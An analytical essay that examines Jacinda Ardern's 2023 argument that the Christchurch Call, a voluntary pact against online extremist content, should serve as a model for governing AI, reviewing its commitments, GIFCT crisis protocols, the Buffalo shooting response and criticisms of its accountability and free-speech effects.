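# Jacinda Ardern's argument that the Christchurch Call is a model for governing AI

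## The Christchurch Call and the 2023 debate on AI

The Christchurch Call is a non-binding agreement under which governments and technology companies promise to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Jacinda Ardern, then prime minister of New Zealand, and Emmanuel Macron, the president of France, launched it in Paris on 15 May 2019, two months after a gunman attacked two mosques in the New Zealand city of Christchurch and broadcast the killings live. In June 2023, some months after leaving office, Ardern argued in *There's a model for governing AI. Here it is*, an opinion article for the Washington Post, that the Call shows how to govern artificial intelligence. Her argument depends on how well the Call has worked against the content it targets and whether its method suits AI. Most published criticism addresses the Call itself rather than her article.

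### The attack and its video

On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 people and injured dozens more at two mosques in Christchurch. He streamed 17 minutes of the attack on Facebook. Sonderby (2019), then Facebook's deputy general counsel, reported in *Update on New Zealand* that the video had fewer than 200 views during the broadcast and about 4,000 before the company removed the original. The first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Before Facebook knew of the video, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

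The harm came mainly from copies of the video. Facebook removed about 1.5 million of them in the first 24 hours. According to *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), the company's account of what had gone wrong, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million during upload and removed the other 300,000 or so after users had posted them. Roughly one in five of the copies Facebook caught had therefore got past its filters first, and the count leaves out any copies it never found. Ardern wrote that copies were uploaded to YouTube at a rate of one per second.

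Rosen gave two technical reasons for the failure. Facebook's automatic detection needed thousands of examples to learn from, and footage of this sort was too rare to supply them. The tools for recognising copies of a known video then worked poorly because the copies differed so much. Some people re-edited the footage to defeat the filters, while others filmed a television with a phone or recorded their screens. Facebook eventually blocked more than 800 visually distinct versions. Copies also moved between companies' services, so a platform that removed the video could expect it to return from another.

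### What the signatories promised

In her speech at the launch in Paris, Ardern (2019) recalled telephoning Macron about six weeks earlier. Seventeen governments, the European Commission and eight companies, including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter, were the first to sign. The United States did not sign. The White House supported the "overall goals" but cited freedom of expression and of the press, McCulloch reported in *Christchurch Call* (Radio New Zealand, September 2019). The United States joined in May 2021, under a new president.

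The text of the Christchurch Call is three pages long and contains 25 commitments in three lists: five for governments, seven for online service providers (social media companies and similar services) and thirteen for both together. All are voluntary public promises, with no legal penalty for breaking them.

Governments promise to build resistance to extremist ideas through education, enforce existing laws against extremist content, and encourage careful reporting of attacks. They also agree to "consider appropriate action to prevent the use of online services" for spreading the material. The Call's examples include help for smaller companies, industry standards and "regulatory or policy measures", so a government that signs remains free to legislate.

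The providers' list is more specific. Companies promise to prevent uploads of extremist material, publish their rules, offer users an appeal, report regularly on what they remove, and review algorithms that may steer people towards such material. They also promise to "implement immediate, effective measures to mitigate the specific risk" that it spreads through livestreaming, which the Christchurch attacker had used. In the joint list, governments and companies agree to develop ways to respond "rapidly, effectively and in a coordinated manner" after an attack, which "may require the development of a shared crisis protocol".

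"Implement" is firmer than "consider" or "may require", but no commitment has a date or numerical target, and the text does not assign anyone to judge whether a signatory has met its commitments. The nearest thing to a check is the companies' own public reporting. Signatories must also carry out all 25 commitments in ways that respect human rights, including freedom of expression, and a "free, open and secure internet".

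### How the Call is organised

The Call's founders describe its method as multistakeholder cooperation, in which governments, companies, civil society groups and researchers all take part in making decisions. Heads of government and senior company figures set priorities at leaders' meetings. Ardern called these meetings annual, but *Case Study*, an account of the second-anniversary summit by New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT), reports that the pandemic left a gap between September 2019 and May 2021. Participants at that summit agreed on a work plan with four parts: a larger and more diverse membership, better crisis response, more transparent reporting, and research into how algorithms and extremist networks draw people towards violence.

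Between summits, a secretariat of French and New Zealand officials convened working groups and handled the diplomacy. A small Christchurch Call Unit did New Zealand's share of this work. Cabinet documents in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *The Prime Minister's Special Envoy for the Christchurch Call* (2023) describe the unit as a joint venture between that department and the foreign ministry. In May 2024, the two governments handed coordination to a new charity, the Christchurch Call Foundation.

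The Call's commitments bind governments and companies, to the extent that they bind anyone, while the text gives civil society the role of offering expert advice, pressing for transparency and helping users with appeals. Civil society takes part through the Christchurch Call Advisory Network, a body of non-profit organisations, academics and technical specialists. In *The Christchurch Call Leaders Summit 20 September 2022*, the network's co-chairs, Badii, Rahman and Vaughan, wrote that governments and companies had treated civil society as an equal at that year's summit in New York. They called this a first step and asked for a part in decisions as well, without which they thought the Call would not be "truly multistakeholder".

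Membership grew quickly at first, with another 31 countries, UNESCO and the Council of Europe joining in September 2019. The Associated Press' *Jacinda Ardern to begin new role combating online extremism* reported that more than 50 countries had signed up by April 2023, including Britain, Germany, South Korea and the United States. Member companies included Meta (Facebook's parent), Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Zoom. Two months later Ardern gave a much higher figure of more than 120 members because she also counted civil society organisations.

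### GIFCT, hash-sharing and crisis protocols

The Call has no technical system of its own for finding or removing videos. Much of that work goes through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry-founded body through which companies share tools and alerts about terrorist content. GIFCT predates the Call and dates its formation to June 2017, when Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced it. In September 2019, at a meeting that Ardern and Macron led alongside the UN General Assembly, the founding companies said they would turn it into an independent non-profit with its own staff. Companies continued to lead its board.

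GIFCT's main tool is hash-sharing, the sharing of digital fingerprints of known files. A hash is a number that a computer calculates from a video, image or document, and nobody can rebuild the file from it. A company that finds an attack video adds its hash to a common database, with labels describing the content. Other members can then check material on their own services against the database without exchanging the video or any user data. GIFCT distinguishes cryptographic hashes, which identify exact copies, from perceptual hashes, which also identify files that look similar. Perceptual hashes matter more after an attack like Christchurch, where so many of the copies were altered. When a copy's images had changed too much for visual matching, Facebook matched the soundtrack instead.

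Each GIFCT member decides under its own rules how to respond to a match with the database. GIFCT sets the criteria for what the database may include. At first it allowed only images and videos from entities on a United Nations sanctions list, but in 2019 it widened the criteria to include footage that attackers record or stream themselves.

A crisis response protocol is an agreed procedure by which companies and governments alert each other and remove footage during an attack. None existed in March 2019, and New Zealand was, in Ardern's words at the time, "left scrambling to respond to and remove livestreamed hate". Three linked protocols followed, belonging to the Call, GIFCT and the European Union, and MFAT describes them as a single communications network. The EU's protocol is also voluntary (European Commission, *The revised EU Crisis Protocol*, 2023).

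The industry version shows how such a procedure runs. Under GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol*, four conditions must all hold before it starts:

- a terrorist, violent extremist or mass violence event has taken place offline;
- the perpetrator or an accomplice has streamed or recorded video of it;
- the video depicts murder or attempted murder;
- it is spreading on members' platforms, or so widely elsewhere that it will inevitably reach them.

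GIFCT's operating board then declares an incident. Hashes of the video and related material go into the database, and GIFCT alerts its members and the governments concerned. The incident closes once members confirm that the volume of content has noticeably fallen, and a review follows. The conditions are narrow enough that a written manifesto with no video would not trigger the protocol, however widely it spread.

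Governments have their own procedures for connecting to this network. The New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *How NZ responds to online crises* sets out three levels of response, based on how much the content could harm New Zealanders and how fast it is spreading. Most material is handled as ordinary business. The department gives the 2019 attack in Halle, Germany, as an example of a case that calls for closer monitoring, and the Christchurch attack as an example of a full crisis.

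### Spring 2023

Ardern stepped down as prime minister in January 2023 and left parliament in April. Her successor, Chris Hipkins, appointed her Special Envoy for the Christchurch Call from 17 April. She declined any pay for the role, which was to deal with the Call's leaders on Hipkins's behalf and oversee its programme of work. The cabinet approved up to NZ$625,000 over two financial years for staff, travel and events. The terms of reference from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet gave her "no formal decision-making powers" and allowed her to publish personal views if she labelled them as such. When she wrote about AI that June, she had first-hand knowledge of the Call and a stake in its reputation.

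AI was already part of Ardern's work as Special Envoy. In September 2022 she had launched the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, a research project with the United States and technology companies, and under her terms of reference she was to concentrate on it. According to the cabinet paper, the Call's work was expected to turn increasingly to new technologies, including AI. The official announcement of her appointment, carried in Scoop's *Jacinda Ardern Appointed Special Envoy For The Christchurch Call*, focused more narrowly on how terrorists and violent extremists might exploit such technology.

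The public debate about AI that spring was much broader and centred on generative AI, systems that produce text, images, code or other content on request. OpenAI's ChatGPT was the best known. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The letter also called for new regulatory authorities, tracking of the most capable systems and liability for harm. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported that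 more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March. By 5 May, the total was 27,565.

AI companies made proposals of their own. On 16 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing that government intervention "will be critical" to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful systems (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*). He proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. He also wanted federal safety standards and independent audits of AI companies. Altman was asking for binding regulation, meaning rules set in law and enforced by a public authority, which his own company would have to obey.

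Ardern grouped Altman with Brad Smith of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google, who she said had also put forward "blueprints for governing AI" that month. She knew Microsoft and Google from the Call, which both companies had signed in 2019, and Smith was one of the executives she met in New York that September to discuss its next steps. Her article appeared on 9 June, less than four weeks after the Senate hearing.

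## Ardern's case for the Call as a model

In her article, Ardern discussed how people should work out rules for AI and left open what the rules should say. "I'm no AI expert," she wrote, and she declined to argue "the finer details of what oversight should include". Her "strong views" were about how oversight is developed, and she attributed them to "bitter experience". She proposed no safety standard or licensing test, but it would be unfair to fault her for that, because she was offering a way for governments, companies and others to arrive at one.

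### The argument step by step

Much of her reasoning stands in a short passage that NZEDGE's *Jacinda Ardern Says There's a Model to Govern AI* reproduced. Together with her account of the Call, it comes to this:

1. Many people want guardrails for AI, but "no one seems able to tell us exactly how to build them".
2. The technology is changing too quickly for "any single regulatory fix".
3. Solutions therefore have to adapt, work across jurisdictions, and anticipate problems as well as respond to them.
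4. Governments cannot manage this alone. Everyone shares the responsibility, "including those who develop AI in the first place".
5. The Christchurch Call brought governments, companies, academics and civil society together, and they made progress as well as building consensus.
6. Governments and companies should therefore use the same method for AI.

By June 2023 there were fairly detailed proposals for guardrails, including those in the Future of Life Institute's open letter and Altman's plan for a licensing agency. Ardern was impatient with the letter ("There's no time for open letters"), but her complaint makes more sense as one about method. Altman's agency would have to decide which capabilities require a licence, and someone would have to persuade other countries to recognise its decisions. Ardern was writing about who should work together to settle such questions.

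Ardern's point about speed draws on the aftermath of the Christchurch attack, when a government in a hurry might have legislated only about livestreams. One question she remembered facing was "Would we regulate in haste?" In October 2023 she told a panel at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum (IGF) that the Call's founders had chosen a wider brief because violent extremists would move on to other tools, according to the captions of IGF's *Town Hall #7 AI, Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (2023). Leaders who meet regularly to reset priorities can keep up with such changes more easily than a parliament that has to keep amending a statute.

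The companies that build AI also know the most about it. Ian Bremmer, president of the consultancy Eurasia Group, said in a discussion with Ardern that governments "don't have the expertise, they don't have the resources", according to GZERO Media's *Hearing the Christchurch Call*. If he was right, rule-makers need the developers' help whatever form the rules take.

Ardern argues from the example of the Call to AI. She wrote that "it is possible" to bring these groups together and make progress. One success is enough to prove that, but not that the same method would suit a different technology. She thought it would because she believed that AI requires quick, adaptable, cross-border cooperation and that the Call had supplied it.

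### "The only option"

Ardern wrote, "I see collaboration on AI as the only option." She may have meant only that nothing will work unless governments, companies and civil society cooperate or, more strongly, that cooperation should replace binding regulation.

Her premises support only the modest reading. If governments lack the knowledge and reach to act alone, they need partners, but it does not follow that they should do without laws. The open letter had asked for several measures together, and an agency like the one Altman proposed could revise its requirements as the technology changed. Neither was a "single regulatory fix", in the sense of one measure passed once. To rule out these proposals, Ardern would have needed to show that regulators cannot keep up with the technology, cannot work with their counterparts abroad, or cannot learn from companies.

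Ardern does not seem to have wanted to rule out regulation, and the Call itself does not. At the IGF panel she said governments should not take a solely regulatory approach, though regulation was "an important part". On surveillance and civil liberties, she wanted established human rights practice and privacy law to be the "fall-back position". Others have also treated the Call as compatible with compulsion. An article on interest.co.nz cited it as a precedent for New Zealand to join like-minded countries in pressing technology companies to accept safeguards, including mandatory human oversight.

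The drawback of the modest reading is that most supporters of regulation could agree with it. Even Karoline Edtstadler, an Austrian politician and former judge who was on the panel with Ardern to defend binding law, said that governments "cannot do it alone". The disagreement begins when a company refuses to cooperate. Edtstadler recalled that when she invited social media platforms to discuss online hatred in 2020, they told her that they were already good at deleting it and that Austria needed no law. Austria still passed one, which from January 2021 required platforms to report on their work and give users a button for complaints. By 2023, she said, almost all of them were "quite okay" with it.

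Edtstadler was describing her own country's experience, not criticising the Call or Ardern's article. She had also promoted the law, so her view of how well it was received is not neutral. But when talks failed to produce agreement, the government could still act, whereas under a voluntary agreement the other members can only keep trying to persuade.

Ardern's answer was peer pressure. She told the panel that when the Call's companies met as a group, those willing to do the least "were pulled up" by those willing to do the most. A company alone with a regulator might take advantage of the regulator's unfamiliarity with the technology, but this is much harder in front of competitors who understand it. This is probably her best argument for the method, because it explains how cooperation could change what a company does. However, it requires the reluctant company to attend. A regulator could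 also get much the same benefit by summoning several companies together, so the argument supports joint meetings more than it supports voluntary commitments.

### The evidence she cited

Ardern supported her case with results from the Call's first four years. She credited its crisis protocols with the quick response to the livestream of a 2022 shooting in Buffalo, New York. She added that companies and countries had taken steps to prevent attackers from livestreaming, and that GIFCT had gained dedicated funding and staff. She also stressed that the founders had moved fast, bypassing existing bodies that "weren't equipped to deal with this problem".

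All of this concerns extremist content. Her closest link to AI was the Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, in which Twitter and Microsoft joined the New Zealand and US governments. The four partners worked with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops open-source privacy software.

The Initiative grew out of a dispute over access to social media companies' data. Algorithms choose much of what people see on social media, and the Call's members had promised to find out whether those choices draw users towards extremist material. Outside researchers could hardly check, because a company that shared the necessary data might expose its users' private information and its own trade secrets. *OpenMined*, a page on the British government's website, describes "complex negotiations" among the Call's members over these concerns. Each secure arrangement also took so much time and money that independent researchers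 typically studied a single platform, according to the launch statement, which Hearn (2022) reposted for the American Chamber of Commerce in New Zealand in *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes*.

The partners' solution was software that lets researchers study data without receiving it. The data stay on the company's computers. A researcher sends code to run there and gets back only the results, within limits that the company's data policies set. The partners planned to combine this "remote execution" with several other techniques:

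- Differential privacy adds random noise to results, so that they reveal very little about any one user.
- Federated learning trains a model on several sets of data without gathering them in one place.
- Secure multi-party computation lets organisations calculate a joint result while hiding their own data from one another.

With all of these in place, a researcher could in principle follow the effects of algorithms across many platforms, and no government would need to see private user data.

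The partners expected the first project to take about nine months and cost roughly US$1.5 million. OpenMined would build the software and test it on artificial data, and then trusted researchers would use it on real data. Twitter offered its 2021 study of how its algorithms amplified content, so that outsiders could try to replicate the findings. Microsoft's *Expanding our commitments to countering violent extremism online* (2022) backed the project as part of a broader call for "greater transparency from industry". Peer pressure had not brought in Facebook or Google, two of the companies whose algorithms mattered most, and RNZ (2022) pointed out their absence at the time.

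In the first phase, outside researchers audited the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion, according to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) dates this phase to 2023 and calls the Dailymotion work the first use of an integrated tool of this kind for external research on social media.

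Ardern wrote that the Initiative had "much wider ramifications" than its original purpose of preventing radicalisation, because it could reveal more about how AI and people interact. This is reasonable, since recommendation algorithms are a form of AI and a technique for inspecting one company's private system could be useful for inspecting others. But inspecting a system does not change it, and in October 2023 Ardern said that deciding what to do about the researchers' findings would be "the critical next step".

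She stretched the evidence further when she wrote that the Call had "anticipated the emerging challenges of AI" from its start. The 2019 commitments do cover algorithms that recommend content, and MFAT's *Christchurch Call Leaders' Summit 2022, New York* records that leaders at the September 2022 summit discussed how new technology might affect their work. But the 2023 debate was mostly about generative AI, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only after that summit.

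The Initiative's timetable is also awkward for an argument that depends on speed. It took four years to get past the dispute over privacy, and Ardern told the IGF panel that it "took too long". Austria's law on online platforms took about a year from the start of the process to entry into force, although Edtstadler had expected a European law to need at least two. The tasks were different, since Austria demanded reports and complaint buttons while OpenMined had to solve a technical problem. Even so, the Call's members agreed on principles in two months but needed years for one of the harder commitments, which shows that cooperation can be as slow as legislation once it reaches the details.

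### Her case in late 2023

Ardern returned to the problem of working across borders that autumn, on a 20 September panel with Bremmer and Microsoft's Brad Smith. Microsoft hosted the panel during the UN General Assembly with GZERO Media, a news company Bremmer founded. Ardern said some people believe they should be able to publish almost anything online, while in some countries people cannot publish anything at all. According to GZERO Media's *Fighting online hate*, she wanted countries to put shared values, including human rights and an open internet, before their national interests. She said they should "establish the value set" and agree on what the problem was, which would bring them into talks.

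The Call starts from shared values, which makes agreement easier among those who hold them but excludes governments that will not accept its conditions on human rights and an open internet. Ardern acknowledged in Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023) that this "does complicate, in some cases, membership". She said that non-democracies, and companies based in them, could still apply the Call's standards without joining. Her article had asked for solutions that work across jurisdictions, but in these countries she was relying on governments to follow an agreement they had not signed.

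By then, Ardern's work regularly involved AI companies. A list of her engagements from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Official Information Act request relating to meetings and events* (2024), includes meetings with OpenAI in July and November. On 2 November she gave the keynote at an AI governance conference held by the International Association of Privacy Professionals.

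Eight days later, Ardern spoke to Axios in Paris, where OpenAI and Anthropic were joining the Call. She knew that some of her progressive allies regarded technology companies as "complicit in very direct harms", but called herself a "techno-pragmatist". She thought public distrust of AI owed as much to social media as to AI itself. Social media companies had followed a pattern of "harm first, retrofit solutions later", and she took the AI companies' openness as an acknowledgement of this pattern. She had similarly told the IGF panel that one of the main lessons of the previous decade should be to put guardrails in place beforehand.

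This committed her more firmly to the view that cooperation should start before the harm. OpenAI described a somewhat different approach. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Axios that the company's most important safety strategy was to "iteratively deploy our technology as it improves". Gradual release may keep problems small, but a company that relies on release to learn about problems will discover some of them after the public does.

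In the same interview, Ardern made her most concrete proposal for AI: "Let's crowd-source the red-teaming". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model do something harmful to find its weaknesses. She suggested sharing this work because AI start-ups were preoccupied with survival and social media companies were cutting the teams that dealt with abuse. The idea resembles GIFCT's hash-sharing, which also leaves each company to decide what to do with the shared findings. That arrangement is easier to accept for a video that a platform can delete than for a model with a dangerous flaw. Joint testing does not settle who would decide whether the company could still release such a model.

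### Statements since 2025

At the 2025 Paris Peace Forum, Ardern said, "We can't let crisis be the catalyst for future cooperation," according to GZERO Media's *Jacinda Ardern and Lisa Monaco on cybersecurity, AI, and protecting democracy*. The Call itself had begun with a crisis, and in September 2023 she recalled that after the 2019 attack "we had the attention of social media platforms". In Paris she was asking for cooperation without such a shock. She also said that AI could either disrupt radicalisation or increase it, and that smaller operators needed access to protective tools (GZERO Media, 2025).

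She was more relaxed about jobs. At a business conference that year, she argued that AI would redefine work rather than wipe it out, according to TechRadar's *Former New Zealand Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern says we should reframe*. She wanted governments to help workers through the change with measures such as income insurance and lifelong learning.

On 5 March 2026 Ardern took an unpaid position on the Global Advisory Council of LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to develop highly capable AI that is "safe-by-design". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is its scientific director. In LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand* (2026), she called the choice between technological progress and safety a "false debate". The role fits her wish to prevent harm, but LawZero is a developer, and her statement did not address how governments should regulate the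 industry.

Three days later, at the Sydney Opera House, she called for social media platforms to take more responsibility for what they distribute, as publishers do. *Jacinda Ardern calls for stronger social media accountability in preventing online harm* (McNamara, 2026) reported her complaint that current regulation scrutinises individual users more than the platforms. Treating platforms as publishers would suggest giving them legal duties, but she was talking about social media, and her remarks do not show that she wants the same for AI developers.

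## Does the Christchurch Call work?

Ardern's argument depends on the Call having made real progress against extremist content. As an example, she and the Call's defenders usually cite the 2022 shooting in Buffalo, New York. That case is unusually well documented because Ofcom, the British communications regulator, held more than 20 meetings with platforms, officials and researchers to find out what had happened online.

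### Buffalo

On 14 May 2022 a white supremacist killed ten people and wounded three at a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York. He had copied large parts of the Christchurch attacker's manifesto and, like him, streamed from a camera on his helmet. His broadcast on Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming site, lasted about 25 minutes and mostly showed him driving. Twitch cut it off less than two minutes after the violence began, and according to Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack* (2022) no more than 28 people saw any of it live. Facebook had not interrupted the Christchurch broadcast. Abdur Razzuq of New Zealand's Federation of Islamic Associations drew this contrast when he defended the Call in Newstalk ZB's *Christchurch Call achievements defended but tech experts question its future* (2024).

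The improvement was real, but the crisis protocols cannot have caused it. GIFCT activated its protocol about two hours after the attack, and its database can match only footage that someone has already recorded and flagged. Twitch relied on its own round-the-clock moderation and probably on a viewer who reported the stream, as an expert told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022). The Call may have helped indirectly, since Twitch's owner, Amazon, had promised as a signatory to reduce the risks of livestreaming. But British rules in force since November 2020 also required Twitch to protect users from terrorist material, under Ofcom's supervision.

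Stars and Stripes' *Only 22 saw the Buffalo shooting live. Millions have seen it since* (2022), a reprinted Washington Post report, traced one copy of the video to Streamable, a small video site outside GIFCT, where it got more than 3 million views. Many of the viewers came from larger sites. One Facebook link was shared 46,000 times and stayed up for more than ten hours, and some users who reported it were told that it broke no rules. When the Post emailed Streamable early on the Sunday, it got an automatic reply that staff worked Monday to Friday.

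GIFCT's members could block uploaded copies of the video, but their shared database did not yet cover links to copies elsewhere. *Incident Response* (2022), GIFCT's review of the case, acknowledges that the organisation had announced this addition the year before but had not finished it. Members added about 740 distinct images and 130 distinct videos to the database during the roughly 25 hours that the protocol ran. According to GIFCT, these numbers reflect how hard people tried to produce new variants, not how far the footage spread.

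Axios later wrongly credited the Call's protocol with a "comprehensive takedown" of the Buffalo footage. In the Counter Extremism Project's *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online*, digital forensics specialist Hany Farid more accurately described the companies as "widely unsuccessful" in stopping re-uploads.

It is less clear whether the protocols limited the spread of the Buffalo video. Ofcom thought that the Call, GIFCT and similar bodies had made a "notable impact" since 2019, and some of the experts it interviewed agreed. But it also compared Buffalo with a shooting spree in Memphis that September, which the gunman partly streamed on Facebook. GIFCT activated the same protocol both times, yet the Buffalo video spread much more widely. Ofcom inferred that the industry's response had played "very little role" in how far the videos spread, and that a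 small group of committed followers accounted for the difference.

Both findings could be true, because a protocol might halve the circulation of two videos and still leave one far more popular than the other. But neither Ofcom nor GIFCT estimated what would have happened without the protocol, so the "notable impact" is based on expert opinion.

The attacker's own writing gives some evidence that precautions matter. Facebook had tightened its livestreaming rules after Christchurch, and he wrote that he chose Twitch over Facebook partly because Facebook's rules could limit the video's reach. He still livestreamed the attack on Twitch.

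### Activations and later attacks

In 2024 Ardern used a broader measure of success, saying that the Call's response model had been activated more than 300 times. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists only 20 activations between the Halle attack in October 2019 and the end of 2024, eight of them at the top level. The EU's protocol accounts for little of the difference, since it had been used only once by October 2022.

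Her figure may include the messages that GIFCT and its members exchange about attacks. If so, it measures how often companies alerted one another to an attack. By June 2022 they had done so for more than 270 attacks in 41 countries, but had activated the top-level protocol only three times. The alerts are useful, but most led to no activation.

Ardern told Axios in November 2023 that, in the weeks after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, members had often not "deployed appropriately" the protocols they had agreed. Some firms were moderating less than before, which she linked to cuts in jobs and budgets. Leaders of the Call conceded in a paper that a "massive amount" of terrorist content had spread since the attack. GIFCT had rated the attack an "Incident", the lowest of its three levels at the time. Under the rules GIFCT described in 2022, members shared hashes of an attack's footage at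 the two higher levels.

A voluntary agreement has to make companies willing to act, as well as give them a good procedure to follow. Defenders could argue that a good procedure remains good even when companies neglect it, but this does not help Ardern much.

Attackers have also changed their methods. On 18 May 2026 gunmen killed three people at the Islamic Center of San Diego while at least three others watched on video calls. One call ran on the messaging app Signal, and a recording later reached websites devoted to gore, according to CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show*. When a call is private, a platform's moderators have little chance to stop the stream, as Twitch did in Buffalo. The morning after the attack, GIFCT (2026) activated its procedure for attackers' own footage.

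GIFCT made 28 activations in 2026 up to 10 November, ten of them for content that perpetrators had produced. It revised its categories in September 2025, so any increase over earlier years may not simply reflect more attacks or more effort. Still, the Call's stated aim is to eliminate such content, and by that standard it has failed. A fairer standard is whether the content now spreads less than it would without the Call. It probably does on members' platforms, but the evidence is thin.

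### Who checks the signatories

The evidence is thin partly because the Call's members have to report so little. Axios found "virtually no reporting requirements", and Google and Microsoft were the only companies in the 2023 progress report. A company could therefore cut its moderation staff and still take credit for having signed. At the 2019 launch, Ardern had asked platforms to publish regular progress reports, according to the NZ Herald.

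The day after the launch, Alexander Gillespie, a professor of international law at Waikato University, wrote in *Christchurch Call: No clear target but let's salute a start to reform* (2019) that the Call's soft wording committed the signatories to very little and left them to police themselves. He still welcomed it as a start, because no binding international law governed multinational companies. That defence was fair in 2019, but it was much weaker by the time Axios examined the Call four years later.

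GIFCT fills part of the gap by requiring applicants to publish regular transparency reports and handle users' appeals. But TikTok, for instance, was not a member when Ofcom wrote, and GIFCT's operating board consisted of its four founding companies. BSR, a consultancy that assessed GIFCT's effects on human rights, thought this arrangement could not last and suggested sharing decisions with other groups.

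Attendance has been a problem too. *Dame Jacinda Ardern's Christchurch Call grows* (Witton, 2023) reported that Macron criticised Google and Meta for staying away from the Call's meeting in November 2023. Their absence weakened the peer pressure Ardern's method relies on, but it does not prove that either company was breaking its promises, and Google had contributed to the progress report.

Meta tested the Call in a different way when it loosened its moderation rules in January 2025. Paul Ash, the chief executive of the Christchurch Call Foundation, was confident that the company remained committed to removing terrorist content, according to The Spinoff's *What does Mark Zuckerberg's big pivot mean for the Christchurch Call*. Ash depends on Meta's goodwill, so he had reason to be diplomatic, but he may well have been right. The Lowy Institute (2025), an Australian think tank, warned that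 Meta's platforms could become "fertile ground" for extremists even if such removals continued. A company can keep the Call's central promise and still make recruitment easier by loosening its rules on content the promise doesn't cover.

### Consultation and free speech

Civil society had almost no part in writing the Call. The digital rights group Access Now complained that the organisers drafted the text behind closed doors, met civil society only a day before releasing it, and even then wanted advice on carrying it out rather than on its substance (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Access Now highlights positive elements & shortcomings of Christchurch call*, 2019). In *Christchurch call*, a commentary for the European network EDRi, Fernandez (2019) reported that Ardern herself said consultation had been "sacrificed" for speed. Fernandez also noted that anti-racism groups and organisations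 from the Global South were missing from the meeting.

The meeting's facilitator remembered it more warmly, writing in InternetNZ's *Reporting back* that Ardern came early, stayed longer than planned and let the discussion shape her later talks with other leaders. But Badiei (2024), in *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation Should Be Governed By Its Multistakeholder Community*, recalled that the governments allowed no changes to the text. She also thought that the Call had since "come a long way", partly through its advisory network. Ardern counts the founders' speed among the Call's strengths, but it limited the participation that she also claims for the Call.

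Fernandez also believed that the governments had avoided challenging social media companies' business model in order to get the companies to sign. These companies earn more from advertising when people stay to look at polarising or violent material. Ardern opened the Paris summit by asking companies to review business models that can draw users towards radicalisation, but in the signed text they committed only to reviewing their algorithms. A voluntary agreement is unlikely to threaten companies' main source of income, because they can refuse to sign it.

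The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy scholars, objected to the Call's method of having governments press platforms to remove speech. Courts and due process restrain a liberal government that censors people directly, and users can leave a platform if they dislike what it removes on its own initiative. The group argued that the Call's method is the "worst of both worlds" because it lets state power escape legal limits and private power escape competition.

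The usual reply is that the Call includes conditions on human rights and an open internet, which MFAT describes as its basis. Access Now and Fernandez credited the Call for these safeguards, while the Internet Governance Project found them unconvincing. Like the Call's other commitments, they are unenforceable. The Call also does not define "terrorist and violent extremist content". Fernandez feared that companies would delete legitimate dissent or evidence of war crimes, as had happened with material from Syria. Shared hashes can make such mistakes worse, since one wrong entry may lead several platforms to remove the same video. The video's owner can appeal to each company, but the Call provides no independent body to hear the case.

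Libertarian critics went further. In *To Fight 'Extremism,' Journalists Are Praising Online Censorship*, published in the American magazine Reason, Nick Gillespie (2019) accused the signatories of treating "the delusional rants of idiots" like footage of mass shootings. His example was Facebook's ban on the broadcaster Alex Jones and the preacher Louis Farrakhan, but Facebook had imposed that ban under its own rules before the Call existed. He was also appalled that New Zealanders could go to prison for possessing the attacker's video or manifesto. That was New Zealand law, which went much further than the Call.

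Others attacked Ardern's wider views on speech. At the United Nations in September 2022, she asked how countries could tackle climate change "if people do not believe it exists", and proposed that they "start with" violent extremism and terrorist content. Reason's *New Zealand P.M. Jacinda Ardern Peddles Government Censorship to an International Audience* described the Call as part of a campaign of informal government pressure on platforms. The American law professor Jonathan Turley concluded that her solution was to silence people with opposing views. Neither was discussing her AI article. In the passages Reason quoted, she does not propose silencing climate sceptics, and the Call does not cover climate scepticism. But "start with" leaves open how far she would go, and the Call does not resolve this because it never defines the content it targets.

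### From secretariat to charity

New Zealand stopped paying for the Call's secretariat on 30 June 2024. Christopher Luxon, the prime minister, praised the Call's work on the Buffalo shooting and described the change as a natural next step, with member governments and companies to provide the money from then on. Howell and Potgieter (2025), in the journal Policy Quarterly, attributed the decision to financial pressure and a new government's priorities. ACT, a party in Luxon's coalition, welcomed the decision and warned in *Taxpayers off the hook for Ardern's pet project* against governments and corporations "colluding to decide what information people can and can't see".

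The Christchurch Call Foundation became a registered charity on 27 May 2024, and Ardern went from special envoy to unpaid patron. The Call has so far survived without public money, though some commentators doubted it would. The New Zealand Charities Register's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* records income of about NZ$3.7 million and spending of about NZ$2.3 million in the year to March 2025.

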